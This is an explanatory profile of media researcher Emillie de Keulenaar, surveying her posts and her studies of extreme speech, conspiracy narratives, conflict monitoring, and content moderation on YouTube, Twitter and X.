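# Emillie de Keulenaar: career and research on content moderation, contested narratives and AI-generated speech

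## Who is Emillie de Keulenaar, and what posts has de Keulenaar held?

Emillie de Keulenaar is a media researcher who studies how online platforms, their users and, more recently, AI language models determine what people may say in public. She took a degree in the history of political thought before she turned to the internet, and she approaches the subject much as a historian might. In the doctoral project she outlined on her University of Groningen staff page, *E.V. (Emillie Victoria) de Keulenaar, MA*, she treats the moderation of speech as a social and political practice that has its own history and that platforms inherited.

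Content moderation here means the rules and techniques a platform uses to remove, hide, label or downrank what users post. It requires judgements about values even when the rules look plain. *Histories and Ruptures in Platform Governance* (Guarna, de Keulenaar and colleagues, 2025), a set of four conference papers, includes Tomás Guarna's account of an early case. In July 2004 the auction site eBay took down a listing for the bathtub in which Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassin had stood, under a policy on items that portray violence. The seller, a Memphis judge named D'Army Bailey, had founded the National Civil Rights Museum and wanted to raise money for it. A small committee of employees argued for hours. One of them objected that eBay judged items, not people, and that considering the seller's identity would complicate many later cases. The committee eventually ruled that the bathtub had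 historic value and allowed the listing.

Deplatforming is the removal of a user or group from a platform. Demotion leaves a post online but ranks it lower, so that fewer people see it. Users call this shadow banning, and they may never learn that it has happened to their posts. Outside researchers also have trouble seeing what platforms moderate. Rogers (2025) points out in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* that platforms screen out a good deal before publication. Their entries in the European Union's database of moderation decisions amount to counts by category, with no reference to the removed posts.

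De Keulenaar addresses that trouble with digital methods, which use the web's own data, such as links, rankings and removal notices, to study society and platforms. Rogers gives an example from journalism. In 2016 Craig Silverman of BuzzFeed News entered election keywords into BuzzSumo, a tool that lists web pages by the engagement they draw on Facebook. He compared the twenty best-performing "fake news" sources with the twenty best-performing mainstream ones, and found that the fake news drew more engagement just before the US presidential election. He needed no survey or access to Facebook's internal records, but he had to decide for himself which sites to classify as fake news and which as mainstream. His choice to count openly partisan sites as fake news later caused controversy, because most of them were right-wing.

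### Education and the early work on diplomacy

De Keulenaar earned an honours BA in liberal arts and sciences at Leiden University College in the Netherlands, where she followed the Global Challenges programme and graduated magna cum laude. She took a minor in the history of Latin American political thought at the University of São Paulo. She then completed an MA in intellectual history and the history of political thought at University College London and Queen Mary University of London, followed by a research master's in new media and digital culture at the University of Amsterdam. The CV on her University of Groningen page lists these degrees without years.

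De Keulenaar later returned to both of the earlier subjects. With Marcelo Alves dos Santos Junior, de Keulenaar studied how American platforms moderated Brazil's 2022 elections. The first research question of the doctorate is what modern history the moderation of speech derives from, which is primarily a question of intellectual history.

De Keulenaar's first research post was an internship in 2015–16 at Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations. Her earliest listed publication, "Critical Digital Diplomacy as a Global Challenge: The South Korean Experience", is about digital diplomacy, the conduct of foreign relations through digital media. She wrote it with Jan Melissen, a scholar of diplomacy, and it appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. The same year they presented the Korean case at a conference in Louvain on middle powers, states with some international influence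 but much less than a great power. She gave a talk at Oxford on technology and diplomacy in 2018, and in 2019 published a chapter she wrote alone on how theory can inform diplomatic practice. Her later academic publications do not cover the subject, though she was soon working among diplomats again for the United Nations.

### Two Amsterdam groups

By 2018 she had turned to the political subcultures of the fringe web, which she wrote about for the Open Intelligence Lab (OILab), one of two research groups in Amsterdam to which she has belonged. OILab is a collective of scholars from several disciplines who study online political subcultures and little-researched corners of the web, combining digital methods with qualitative and theoretical work. Its name comes from the slogan that data is the new oil. Members publish papers and a blog, give public talks and sometimes make artistic projects.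 One of de Keulenaar's first pieces for the group used YouTube's related-video suggestions to follow the rise and fall of "Kekistan", an invented country that began as an internet joke. Another dealt with the far-right publisher Arktos. The Centre for Digital Humanities' *OIL Lab guest lecture* (2021) was an online session in Utrecht at which she and Sal Hagen, another member, discussed their work with a reading group on digital methods.

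The second group, the Digital Methods Initiative, belongs to the media studies department of the University of Amsterdam. While OILab is organised around a subject, the Initiative is organised around a way of working that its researchers apply to whatever platform they are studying. Its 2025 volume on content moderation covers services including YouTube, Telegram, Pornhub, Amazon's bookshop, the app stores and chatbots, with a different team on nearly every chapter. De Keulenaar wrote the chapter on Twitter and its successor X.

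She came to the subject of content moderation at a good moment. Rogers recalls that in 2014 *Wired* still put "content moderation" in quotation marks when it described the offices in the Philippines where workers had a few seconds to decide whether a picture should stay up. Facebook's internal rulebook for moderators was secret until *The Guardian* published parts of it in 2017, and the company made its guidelines public the year after. The first big scholarly books on the subject, by Tarleton Gillespie and Sarah Roberts, came out in 2018 and 2019. The pandemic then made moderation a subject of general political dispute.

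### Posts from 2015 to 2025

The table follows de Keulenaar's University of Groningen CV, dated 17 January 2024, for everything up to the doctorate. The last two rows come from later sources.

| Years | Post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Research intern | Clingendael |
| 2018–2020 | Junior researcher, Time Machine project | University of Amsterdam |
| 2018 onwards | Researcher | No employer given |
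| 2019–2020 | Lecturer in media theory and new media and digital culture | University of Amsterdam |
| 2019–2020 | Junior researcher | Utrecht University |
| 2020 | Research assistant | King's College London |
| 2020–2021 | Research fellow, "Infodemic" project on COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Arts and Humanities Research Council project (UK) |
| 2020 onwards | Research consultant | UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs, Innovation Cell |
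| 2021 onwards | PhD candidate | University of Groningen |
| 2024 | Intern, Social Media Collective | Microsoft Research |
| 2025 | Postdoctoral researcher | University of Copenhagen |

The CV row without an employer probably refers to her work with two Amsterdam groups, OILab and the Digital Methods Initiative. The Social Media Collective's *Welcoming our new SMC postdoc and 2024 interns!* (2024) introduces her as a researcher at both, and her first OILab pieces appeared in the year that row begins.

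Between 2018 and 2020, de Keulenaar held several short posts at once, including one teaching undergraduate media theory at Amsterdam and a research job in Utrecht. In 2020 she began consulting for the UN, which led her to study online speech in places at war or close to it, and she was still a consultant there in mid-2024. In 2021 she gave two sessions for the UN Development Programme in Georgia, one on digital methods and one on hate speech in the South Caucasus.

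De Keulenaar began her doctorate at Groningen in 2021. Her thesis, "Norm and technique: speech moderation across contested public spheres", is a collection of articles, many of them co-written, about how disputes over acceptable speech shaped what platforms do to content. In 2024, while writing it, she interned with the Social Media Collective, a Microsoft Research group that takes in doctoral students for social research on technology. There she studied the careful, hedged language that chatbots produce on touchy questions, a subject she returned to in *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech* (de Keulenaar, 2025).

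Some of her work is for readers outside universities. In 2021 she wrote four how-to guides for First Draft, an organisation that trained journalists to deal with misinformation, three of them with R. Smith. They explain, for instance, how to track a YouTube video across the web, or a false story as it moves between 4chan, 8kun and Reddit. The Netherlands Institute for Social Research, a government research body, published a 2023 report she wrote with J. Schaper and Marc Tuters on scepticism about COVID-19 in the media. Her CV also lists coverage by the BBC, *Politico*, the Dutch news programme *Nieuwsuur* and the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri*. Much of it concerns Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter and the storming of government buildings in Brasília in January 2023.

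### The people she works with

Much of this research is joint work, and a few collaborators recur. Richard Rogers holds a chair in new media and digital culture at the University of Amsterdam. He wrote the textbook *Digital Methods* (2013) and edited the Initiative's volume on moderation. He and de Keulenaar wrote a handbook chapter on how to study content after a platform has removed it, and a good part of the thesis uses the method from that chapter. Rogers also describes platforms during the pandemic as "accidental authorities", a phrase he credits to the chapter on Twitter that she wrote with Ivan Kisjes and others.

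Marc Tuters, Assistant Professor in the same field at Amsterdam, shares her interest in fringe politics. Besides the report on COVID-19 scepticism, they wrote a chapter on the "white genocide" and "great replacement" conspiracy theories and how the two merge in poorly moderated parts of the web. He is also first author on a 2019 OILab piece about how users of the message board 4chan viewed YouTube's removals that year.

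Kisjes is de Keulenaar's most frequent collaborator. He shares credit for eight of the sixteen conference presentations on the Groningen CV, the earliest from 2019, on subjects ranging from right-wing reading habits on 4chan to the public relevance of Dutch humanities research. In 2021, he, de Keulenaar and Anthony Burton also published an article on deplatforming, demotion and users' theories about persecution by big technology companies.

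De Keulenaar wrote one of the main studies in her doctoral thesis with João Magalhães and Bharath Ganesh. It is a history of how Twitter defined objectionable content from 2010 until shortly after Musk bought the company, and the *Journal of Communication* published it in 2023. One or both co-authors may have supervised her, but the University of Groningen page lists no supervisors.

### Where de Keulenaar works now

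De Keulenaar moved from Groningen to Copenhagen around 2025. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), a February proposal for a different kind of social platform, lists her as third author and gives Groningen as her university. The author notes in the volume that Rogers edited, whose references run to at least May 2025, list her as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen. The latest dated sources for her affiliation, the conference papers that Guarna and colleagues presented in Brazil in October 2025, also give Copenhagen. Printed affiliations are often out of date, so she may have moved somewhat earlier than these dates suggest.

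None of these sources gives a department or a date for her doctoral defence. She most likely defended between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, since she was still a PhD candidate when the Social Media Collective introduced its interns in 2024, and a postdoctoral post normally requires a finished doctorate. The Groningen page, unchanged since January 2024, still has "MA" after her name.

There is only a hint about the project in Copenhagen. In 2026 de Keulenaar and Diyi Liu, who is also at Copenhagen, published *PlatGovNet, then and now*, a summary of the previous year's conference of the Platform Governance Research Network, which brings together researchers on how platforms govern and how others govern them. In it, they thank the Danish National Research Foundation for supporting the conference through a grant for a project called "Power over platforms?". The subject would suit her well, but the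 acknowledgement covers only the conference, so it is unclear whether the same grant pays for her post.

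## What has de Keulenaar found about extreme speech, disputed stories and armed conflict?

De Keulenaar's first studies of online speech, many of them for OILab, were about fringe communities with their own slang, jokes and reference works. *On Altpedias* (2019), written with Marc Tuters, Ivan Kisjes and Kaspar Beelen, is about Metapedia, Infogalactic and Rightpedia, three far-right wikis that compete with Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to write from a neutral point of view. The people behind the rival wikis reject that rule as a product of liberal consensus politics and openly take sides. But they keep the format and impersonal tone of an encyclopaedia, which makes a partisan view look like general knowledge.

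The four authors used network diagrams and language-processing software to map the vocabulary and outlook of each wiki. They concluded that "alternative facts" of this kind come from a dispute over what knowledge is for, not simply from editors ceasing to care about truth. If so, fact-checks will rarely persuade the editors, because they reject the fact-checkers' standards as well as their results. Patterns of words and links are good evidence that a wiki has its own worldview, but weaker evidence of what its editors sincerely believe.

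### Scientific racism on YouTube

In 2022 de Keulenaar, Tuters and colleagues published an article on what they called a free market in extreme speech on YouTube. They took the term "extreme speech" from Matti Pohjonen and Sahana Udupa, who use it for language that tests the limits of what the mainstream accepts. The category is looser than hate speech because whether a phrase breaks a norm can depend on the setting.

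Dimitri Tokmetzis, a journalist at the Dutch outlet *De Correspondent*, had collected the data in the autumn of 2018: 253,621 video transcripts and about 34 million comments from 950 right-wing channels. For each month, the researchers listed the thirty words that appeared most often within twenty words of "race". They then compiled one vocabulary for accusations of "race baiting" or "playing the race card", one of 103 racist slurs, and one of 45 scientific racism keywords taken from Metapedia's article on race and intelligence. They counted all this separately in transcripts, which show what the hosts supplied, and in comments, which give some idea of what viewers wanted.

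In the transcripts, complaints about race baiting gave way to "race realism", the claim that races differ by nature in traits such as intelligence. By the end of 2017, it was the term hosts most often used together with "race". In the comments, the share of scientific-racist vocabulary hardly changed over the years. The authors took this as possible evidence for the political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips's theory that YouTube's hosts came to serve an existing audience for far-right videos. Slurs also continued in the comments, so the scientific-sounding vocabulary had not replaced them.

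Word counts support only part of that argument. The paper acknowledges that some commenters may have used the terms critically or as a joke. A steady share of comments is also consistent with hosts changing their language for their own reasons. The study did not measure YouTube's recommendations, so it cannot show how much the algorithm contributed.

The closer reading of a single debate is more persuasive. In a four-hour livestream on white nationalism, the far-right activist Richard Spencer faced Carl Benjamin, a YouTuber with a much larger following. The video drew over 600,000 views. In the top comments, viewers wrote a great deal about which man was cleverer and little about Spencer's white ethnostate. They thought Benjamin had lost, which raised Spencer's standing. YouTube's moderation looked for slurs and initially missed racism expressed in scholarly language. The paper recommends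 that platforms judge the ideas in a post rather than its wording.

### Replacement theories and speech affordances

The next case concerns two conspiracy theories. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, describes the "great replacement" in *The Great Replacement* (2022) as the belief that someone is deliberately replacing white European populations through migration and the growth of minority communities. "White genocide" is the belief in a conscious effort to replace white populations by means that include immigration, integration, abortion and violence. The first theory is French and the second American. Both have spread beyond the fringe. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 named his manifesto after the "great replacement". In *Elon Musk’s latest move*, Dezső pointed out that Grokipedia, the encyclopaedia Elon Musk launched in October 2025 as a rival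 to Wikipedia, refers to an "empirical basis" for "white genocide".

In *The Affordances of Replacement Narratives* (2024), de Keulenaar and Tuters followed both theories from 2013 to late 2018 on 4chan's political board and in YouTube's comment sections. They used language processing and network analysis to measure whether the two grew more alike. They found that the theories began to merge, and argued that this was because they circulated in the same poorly moderated places. These places could be parts of a platform, since YouTube moderated its videos to some degree but its comment sections much less.

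An affordance is something an object or design lets people do. De Keulenaar developed the idea of speech affordances in her article "The affordances of extreme speech" (2023) and in the chapter with Tuters. On her University of Groningen page, she defines them as the policies, techniques and user speech cultures that signal what people may and may not say on a platform. She adds that they help content travel between more and less moderated parts of the web and give rise to "counter-spheres", rival spaces whose signals compete with those of the big platforms.

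A platform's policy, filters and audience each affected how, or whether, users could claim that some races are less intelligent than others. On 4chan's political board, they could use the crudest slurs, since moderators rarely stepped in and other users talked the same way. On YouTube in 2017, software filtered for slurs and the audience admired cool reasoning, so Stefan Molyneux, a far-right host, told an interviewer that race realism was a "heartbreaking" fact that he had struggled to accept. In 2019 YouTube tightened its policy and began to penalise users who called a racial group less intelligent, however politely. By the summer of 2020, 35 per cent of the 950 channels in the earlier study had gone, and some far-right users had moved to looser platforms such as Gab and Parler.

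It is much less certain that weak moderation causes the two theories to merge. Both spaces in the chapter were loosely moderated, and there were other reasons for the theories to merge. They share a central claim, and the arrival of large numbers of refugees in Europe in 2015 gave believers in either one the same news to interpret. People who hold such views also seek out places that tolerate them, especially after stricter platforms have banned them, so loose moderation may gather believers without changing what they believe. A good test would add a strictly moderated platform over the same years, or compare YouTube's comments before and after the 2019 rules, which came just after the data end.

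In a paper for the conference panel *Transcoding between Hyper-Antagonistic Milieus* (Hagen, de Keulenaar and colleagues, 2020), de Keulenaar and Jack Wilson set out to compare the period before the removals of 2019 with the period after. They followed fringe vocabulary, rather than banned celebrities, as it moved to BitChute, Gab and Voat and perhaps back. This design is better suited to studying cause, but it concerns the spread of language, not the merging of theories.

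Research by others also suggests that moderation is only part of the explanation. Buehling et al. (2025), in *Veiled conspiracism*, cite earlier work on how a platform's characteristics shape the way people tell conspiracy theories there, and add that few studies have followed such talk across platforms over time. Wallin (2025), in *Incentives of platform design*, compared nine conversations on 4chan, Twitter/X and YouTube about the same documentary. Users were antagonistic on all three platforms, but in different ways, which Wallin attributed to design choices such as 4chan's anonymity. Weak moderation probably helps theories to mix, since users cannot combine material that moderators have taken down. The chapter shows that theories merged in weakly moderated places, but not how much weak moderation contributed.

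### Dutch disputes over refugees and the coronavirus

De Keulenaar has also studied disputes in which television and newspapers took part. With Thomas Poell, Anne Helmond, Bernhard Rieder and Jasmijn Van Gorp, she compared how Dutch television and social media users discussed the "refugee crisis" between 2013 and 2018. Their article appeared in the journal *Convergence*, in July 2024 according to her University of Groningen profile. They treated television as the normative discourse, roughly the one that sets the terms, and traced where users diverged from it. Such differences reflect who posts as well as what the public thinks. Earlier Dutch research had found that the largest group of Twitter users was on the nationalist right.

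That research is part of the background to Schaper, de Keulenaar and Tuters's 2023 report for the Netherlands Institute for Social Research (SCP), *Coronascepsis in de media*. They searched Dutch posts on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, BitChute, 4chan and Telegram from January 2020 to April 2022 for doubts about COVID-19 and the government's response. They read posts, drew up sceptical search terms, and then searched again with the hashtags in the results. They sorted the terms into nine subjects, including 5G, vaccines and international control.

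From the summer of 2020, many more posts questioned politicians' motives or the vaccines' effect. Later, especially on Facebook and Twitter, users moved from specific theories to general talk of hoaxes, lies and discrimination against the unvaccinated. On the loosely moderated platforms, users more often alleged that international bodies controlled Dutch policy, and their tone was slightly more aggressive. This resembles the pattern in the replacement chapter, but the difference between platforms is hard to interpret because the Telegram posts came from an older collection of radical-right and alt-right groups, and there were few Dutch posts on 4chan and BitChute. Schaper and colleagues note that audience and type of post could also explain the difference.

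For the report, the researchers also coded 243 articles from the four biggest Dutch newspapers. Journalists tended to present scepticism as a fight between two camps. Passages were often favourable to scepticism when they quoted a sceptic and hostile when the journalist wrote without citing a source. Few passages explained why a claim was right or wrong.

The finding that dismissal damaged trust comes mainly from the wider SCP project. *Scepticism in the debate around COVID-19* (Schaper and Hartman, 2023) combined the media study with a survey of 2,821 people and interviews with 24. About a fifth of survey respondents gave at least three sceptical answers out of nine. Their scepticism was linked to distrust of institutions and had little connection with mental health, loneliness or how badly the pandemic had affected them. Interviewees recalled officials changing their position on masks and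 vaccines while sounding equally sure each time. According to NL Times' *Dutch gov't must pay attention to skeptical citizens* (2023), the SCP concluded that sceptics had lost trust through several bad experiences in which they felt ignored.

This account is plausible, but it comes largely from the sceptics themselves. A survey from a single period cannot show whether people distrusted the government because it dismissed them or ignored its advice because they already distrusted it. The newspaper analysis supports the claim that journalists often dismissed sceptical views without explanation, but it did not measure the effect on readers.

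The definition of a sceptic also drew criticism. In Kloptdatwel's *Fuckzens en meer merkwaardige keuzes van het Sociaal Cultureel Planbureau* (2023), Pepijn van Erp complained that it covered a very broad group, including people with serious objections to the coronavirus measures. SCP replied in *Antwoorden op vragen over het onderzoek* (2023) that it counted only doubts about official information or the government's good intentions, not criticism of measures. Van Erp still has a point, because one of the nine subjects in the media study was opposition to the measures. The researchers checked that their search terms were sceptical, but it is hard to separate scepticism from such opposition with keywords. Schaper and Hartman also found that criticism of policy often led people into scepticism.

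### Monitoring wars for the United Nations

De Keulenaar also studied armed conflict in her work for the Innovation Cell of the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs. She monitored YouTube, Twitter, Facebook and the Russian social network VK for the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which fought for six weeks in the autumn of 2020 over the disputed territory of Nagorno-Karabakh. In 2023, she presented the approach with A. Rutherford and others as "conflict and reconciliation analytics". Covering reconciliation matters for mediators because a count of hostile posts alone would miss any sign that people on the two sides were willing to talk.

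De Keulenaar gave a talk in 2021 on the opportunities and shortcomings of monitoring the Nagorno-Karabakh war. Promise Institute's *Social Media Content Moderation and International Human Rights Law* (2022) draws on examples of hate speech and disinformation from four platforms before, during and after the fighting. Good Authority's *While Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over Nagorno-Karabakh, their citizens battled* reports that Azerbaijan's leaders blocked or slowed social media throughout the war. It also reports that experienced users got round the restrictions with VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. A fall in Azerbaijani posts might therefore reflect the block rather than a change of mood, and those who still posted were unlikely to be typical of Azerbaijani users.

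She later monitored the war between Russia and Ukraine for the same UN unit. Her University of Groningen CV lists, as press coverage, an April 2022 *Politico* article about Russian diplomats who spread disinformation, a subject close to her early research on digital diplomacy. She also trained conflict monitors and peacebuilders in digital methods. Her session on hate speech for the UN Development Programme in Georgia covered detecting extreme speech on platforms with different levels of moderation. The YouTube study shows why monitors need this training, since someone searching for a list of slurs would have found many in the comments but missed much of the racism in the videos.

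Before these wars, de Keulenaar had argued for a dialogue-based approach to partisan misinformation in a November 2019 essay for the *Security and Human Rights Monitor*. The proposal suits her findings on the Altpedias, where a correction from one side would look to the other like another partisan act. Her 2018 Oxford talk had dealt with programming mediation techniques into YouTube's recommender system, and she returned to platform design in later work.

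Spencer's debate with Benjamin is a difficult case for this idea. They talked for four hours, and the main effect was to give Spencer, a white nationalist, a bigger audience and a better reputation. Such dialogue rewards whoever performs best in front of a crowd. A mediator would have to choose the participants and format more carefully, and decide whether some positions should get a hearing at all.

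### Militarism and bots in Brazil

De Keulenaar and Marcelo Alves dos Santos Junior studied how US-based platforms moderated Brazil's 2022 election, focusing on militarist content. After President Jair Bolsonaro lost, some of his supporters called on the army to step in, and rioters then stormed the government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. The title of the 2023 conference paper, "Dislocated moderation", probably refers to companies writing their rules far from the country where they applied them. A call for the army to "save" the nation contains no slur or explicit threat, and a moderator needs to know about Brazil's military dictatorship of 1964 to 1985 to understand it.

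Coded language made this harder. In an article that de Keulenaar lists among her press coverage, BBC News reported that people had used the code word "Selma's party", a play on a Brazilian military greeting, to invite protesters to the riot. The same list includes a report by the Brazilian outlet *Núcleo* on research that found Telegram crucial to the January attacks.

She also joined a project on "bolsobots", automated or otherwise inauthentic accounts that post for or against Bolsonaro. According to Public Data Lab's *Profiling Bolsobot Networks*, the researchers study these accounts on Instagram, Twitter and TikTok. Because they include accounts on both sides, they can check whether a tactic is peculiar to Bolsonaro's supporters or common in Brazilian campaigning. Like much research on bots, theirs tries to establish whether an account is automated, but they also study what kinds of account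 make up a network, how they promote content together, and how they adapt when platforms get better at catching them. Janna Joceli Omena, de Keulenaar and nine others published an article on the project's visual methods in 2024. De Keulenaar wrote a separate report for the project on disinformation and inauthentic accounts around the social media pages of the UN in Brazil.

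## How does de Keulenaar study moderation, and what did the work on Twitter and X find?

De Keulenaar's doctoral thesis, *Norm and technique*, centres on speech norms, the shared but disputed and changing standards of what people may say in public. Societies develop these norms through long arguments about which parts of their past may be repeated in words or behaviour. European norms against Nazi propaganda, for instance, grew out of the Second World War. On this account, moderation limits the reach of "historical extremes" so that they do not become normal again. Moderation techniques get harsher as posts become more objectionable, from rebuttal to demotion to suspension.

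De Keulenaar studies both what platforms took down and how their rules changed, because users, regulators and technology companies rarely agree for long on what people may say. When they stop agreeing, enforcing the rules gets a platform into trouble, since some people see a removal as basic decency and others see it as censorship.

### How to study a post that has gone

Researchers have long used likes, links and shares as traces of what users do, and tried to remove any distortion the platform added. In the handbook chapter *After Deplatforming* (2025), de Keulenaar and Rogers study that distortion. They use what they call trace research to reconstruct what a platform did to content from traces such as removal notices and changes in rank.

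They begin with archived copies of a platform's policies to learn what it forbids and how it punishes violations. They use these to design search queries likely to return posts at risk of moderation. In a step they call dynamic archiving, they run the queries repeatedly and save each post's text, rank and status. Finally, they compare the copies. If a post drops from fifth place to sixtieth, the platform may have demoted it. If it has vanished, the notice in its place may give a reason. Rogers points out that the notice's exact wording matters because "removed" and "disabled" can refer to action by different parties, the user or the platform.

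In *After deplatforming* (2023), a set of conference papers, de Keulenaar, Alves dos Santos Junior and colleagues applied the method to Brazil's 2022 election. Every six hours, a script recorded the ten latest videos from each of 849 YouTube channels, for a total of 193,482 videos. The researchers also checked posts on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and Telegram. The American platforms mostly moderated electoral disinformation, which had been their main concern since the 2020 US election. Calls for a military coup mostly stayed up, although Brazilian law has safeguards against them.

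The researchers called this moderation "dislocated" in time as well as in place, because platforms relaxed enforcement after the vote and before the riots of January 2023. The evidence on timing is weaker, because most of the missing YouTube videos dated from before October, but older videos also had more time to disappear.

A researcher who counted missing messages as traces of moderation would have wrongly concluded that Telegram moderated strictly. The company seldom removed anything, but users deleted many of their own messages soon after the riots, apparently because they feared the consequences.

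### Twitter's rules before Musk

In *Modulating moderation*, de Keulenaar, Magalhães and Ganesh (2023) traced what Twitter considered objectionable between 2006 and 2022. They compared versions of its rules, then checked how Twitter enforced them on tweets about the 2020 US election and tweets containing slurs. De Keulenaar extended this history to early 2025 in her chapter on X for the volume edited by Rogers.

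At first, Twitter left most moderation decisions to users. In 2010 it described itself as an "aggressively open company" and held users responsible for what they posted. Users could report abuse, but Twitter reserved permanent suspension for direct, specific threats of violence and a few other kinds of post that might lead to physical harm or interest the police.

By January 2016, Twitter was drawing up policies against a growing list of "harms", including hateful conduct and hateful imagery. The Brexit referendum and the US election that year brought scandals over fake news and hate speech. Legislators pressed the company to act, and it responded with more deletions and suspensions.

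These penalties were crude because Twitter had to decide whether a post could stay or go, even when opinion about that kind of post was still shifting. From about 2017 it relied more on graded techniques. It demoted tweets, hid some behind a click-through warning, and introduced a strike system that let users return after a temporary suspension. De Keulenaar and colleagues call this "modulated moderation". Twitter could raise or lower a post's visibility as public standards changed, without finally deciding whether the post was acceptable.

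Conference notes on snurb.info report that the researchers set apart material that governments and international bodies define as objectionable, such as terrorist content. Twitter always acted against this material, but its treatment of other content could change with the government, the company's leadership or pressure from users.

The broad sequence is convincing, but the dates are imprecise. De Keulenaar ends the first period in 2013 in one place and 2016 in another. Twitter's motives are harder to establish. The three researchers conclude that the company was building a "crisis-resistant speech architecture", a system that could survive scandals and changes of norm. The rules fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if Twitter had improvised a response to each scandal, and only internal records could show which happened.

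### The pandemic and theories of persecution

COVID-19 strained the system because there was often no settled expert view to enforce. In a chapter of *The Propagation of Misinformation in Social Media* (2023), edited by Rogers, De Keulenaar, Kisjes and colleagues studied what authoritative sources and their audiences claimed on Twitter about treatments, transmission and prevention. Health organisations and heads of state struggled to agree among themselves or to persuade their followers, and Twitter became an authority itself. It was an "accidental" one because the company had begun by leaving judgement to its users and was now ruling on medical claims.

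*Deplatforming, demotion and folk theories of Big Tech persecution* (de Keulenaar, Burton and Kisjes, 2021) shows how some users interpreted such rulings. The researchers studied YouTube from April to October 2020. Every twenty minutes, their script saved the first three pages of results for 98 queries linked to COVID-19 conspiracy theories. They collected 108,537 videos and about 31.5 million comments. They focused their analysis of rankings on four queries. YouTube's rules explicitly covered two of the subjects, 5G radiation and a supposed plan to put microchips in vaccines. The other two, "depopulation" and a slogan of the QAnon movement, were more likely to count as "borderline" content, which YouTube demotes.

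The researchers also used language-processing software to pick out comments on what YouTube "is" and "does". Conspiracy theorists cited its moderation as proof that it sided with politicians who favoured strict COVID-19 measures. Although YouTube had become a poor place to discuss conspiracy theories, they kept using it as an archive because it was full of clips of politicians and celebrities that they could present as evidence.

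This is good evidence of how believers explained moderation to each other. It does not show that moderation created believers, since people who comment on videos found through conspiracy slogans are likely to already distrust big companies. The article also cites evidence that bans can work. Earlier research by Rogers found that banned celebrities such as Alex Jones had smaller audiences on the platforms they moved to and used milder language there.

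### What changed at X

For her chapter in the volume edited by Rogers, de Keulenaar collected monthly archived copies of Twitter's policies from 2006 to 2025 and counted the words added and removed between versions. Nearly all the policies changed in the summer of 2023 or towards March 2024, after Elon Musk took over the platform on 27 October 2022. Word counts help find when a policy changed but are a poor measure of how much the change mattered, so she also compared the versions line by line. In several policies, "your account will be permanently suspended" became "your account may be suspended", a small edit that gives X far more discretion.

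Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, described the new approach in 2023 as demoting what was "lawful but awful" and deleting what was unlawful. X removed the list of marginalised groups from its hateful conduct policy and kept general categories such as race, religion and disability. Its election policy stopped penalising misleading claims about results and focused on intimidation and other attempts to stop people taking part. In May 2024, X explicitly allowed consensual adult content if users labelled it. Its rules on child abuse stayed as strict as before.

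Some changes went in the opposite direction. X dropped its rule against deliberately using a transgender person's former name or pronouns, then restored it where local law requires it. Much of the approach also predates Musk's ownership. Twitter was already demoting borderline posts and had launched Community Notes, as Birdwatch, in early 2021.

De Keulenaar calls demotion "norm-agnostic" because a platform can use it without deciding whether a post is acceptable. The term overstates X's neutrality, because X still has to decide which posts are awful. In 2024, for example, it reportedly flagged posts for containing the word "cisgender".

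### Did X demote hateful posts about immigration?

To compare the rules with practice, de Keulenaar searched X daily for nineteen Dutch terms related to immigration. Most were neutral, such as the words for "migrant" and "refugee", but they included *omvolking*, a far-right term for population replacement. She collected 23,071 posts. The chapter describes the collection as lasting a month, but the dates it gives, 25 September to 10 October 2024, cover sixteen days.

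She gave each post a "hate score" from 0 to 1 with OpenAI's moderation tool, which estimates how likely a text is to be hateful. She then compared the scores of the first hundred search results with their rank and views. If X was demoting hateful posts, those with high scores should have ranked lower.

They did, but barely, with posts scoring above 0.75 averaging a rank of 51.4, against 49.8 for those below 0.25. The correlation between score and rank was 0.008, practically zero. The correlation between score and views was −0.16, so posts with higher scores had slightly fewer views, but the score would account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in views.

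The difference in average views looks larger, at 4,921 for the highest-scoring group and 14,283 for the lowest, but a few very popular posts account for much of it. When de Keulenaar averaged the logarithm of the views, which reduces the influence of such posts, the lowest-scoring group had only about one and a half times as many views as the highest.

She concludes that demotion works "as intended, but modestly", which is more than the rankings support. However, the test could easily have missed real demotion. X's rules allow it to exclude posts from search, and those posts would never have entered the data. The correlations would also have left out any post that X had pushed below the hundredth result. The study did not cover the main feed, where many users would notice demotion most.

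### The 142 missing posts

On 20 February 2025, more than four months after the collection ended, de Keulenaar checked whether the 1,392 posts that scored above 0.80 were still available. About 10 per cent (142) were not. Users had deleted 20 of these and restricted who could see another 5. For the other 117, X displayed a notice that gave no reason, for example that the page did not exist.

It is unclear how many of the 117 posts, which make up 8.4 per cent of the sample, X removed. X has a separate notice for posts from suspended accounts, and her count lists none of the 142 under it. Some of the 117 may have disappeared because users closed their accounts. Some of the 20 deletions by authors may also have been involuntary, since X's first step against a serious violation is to ask the user to take the post down. The number of removals by X could be anywhere from close to zero to well over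 a hundred.

The firmer finding is that 1,250 posts rated very probably hateful by a widely used classifier were still online months later. This does not prove X failed to apply its own rules, because the classifier's score reflects OpenAI's definition of hate, while X has used a tool from the company Sprinklr that, according to X, defines hate speech more narrowly. X also says that it demotes most such posts rather than deleting them.

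De Keulenaar found that the missing posts were much like those still online, and both groups included explicit slurs against Muslims. This suggests that X enforces its rules inconsistently. Rogers goes a little further in his introduction, reporting no appreciable difference in toxicity between moderated and unmoderated content. But every post in this comparison had scored above 0.80, so the two groups were bound to have similar scores. A better test would have included a sample of low-scoring posts to see whether they disappeared less often.

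### Community Notes on Dutch disputes

Under Musk, X relied more on Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. The algorithm uses past ratings to work out which raters usually agree with each other, then favours notes that win approval from people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. For example, a note that fifty like-minded raters find helpful stays hidden if everyone who usually disagrees with them rejects it, while a note with fewer ratings can appear if both groups approve.

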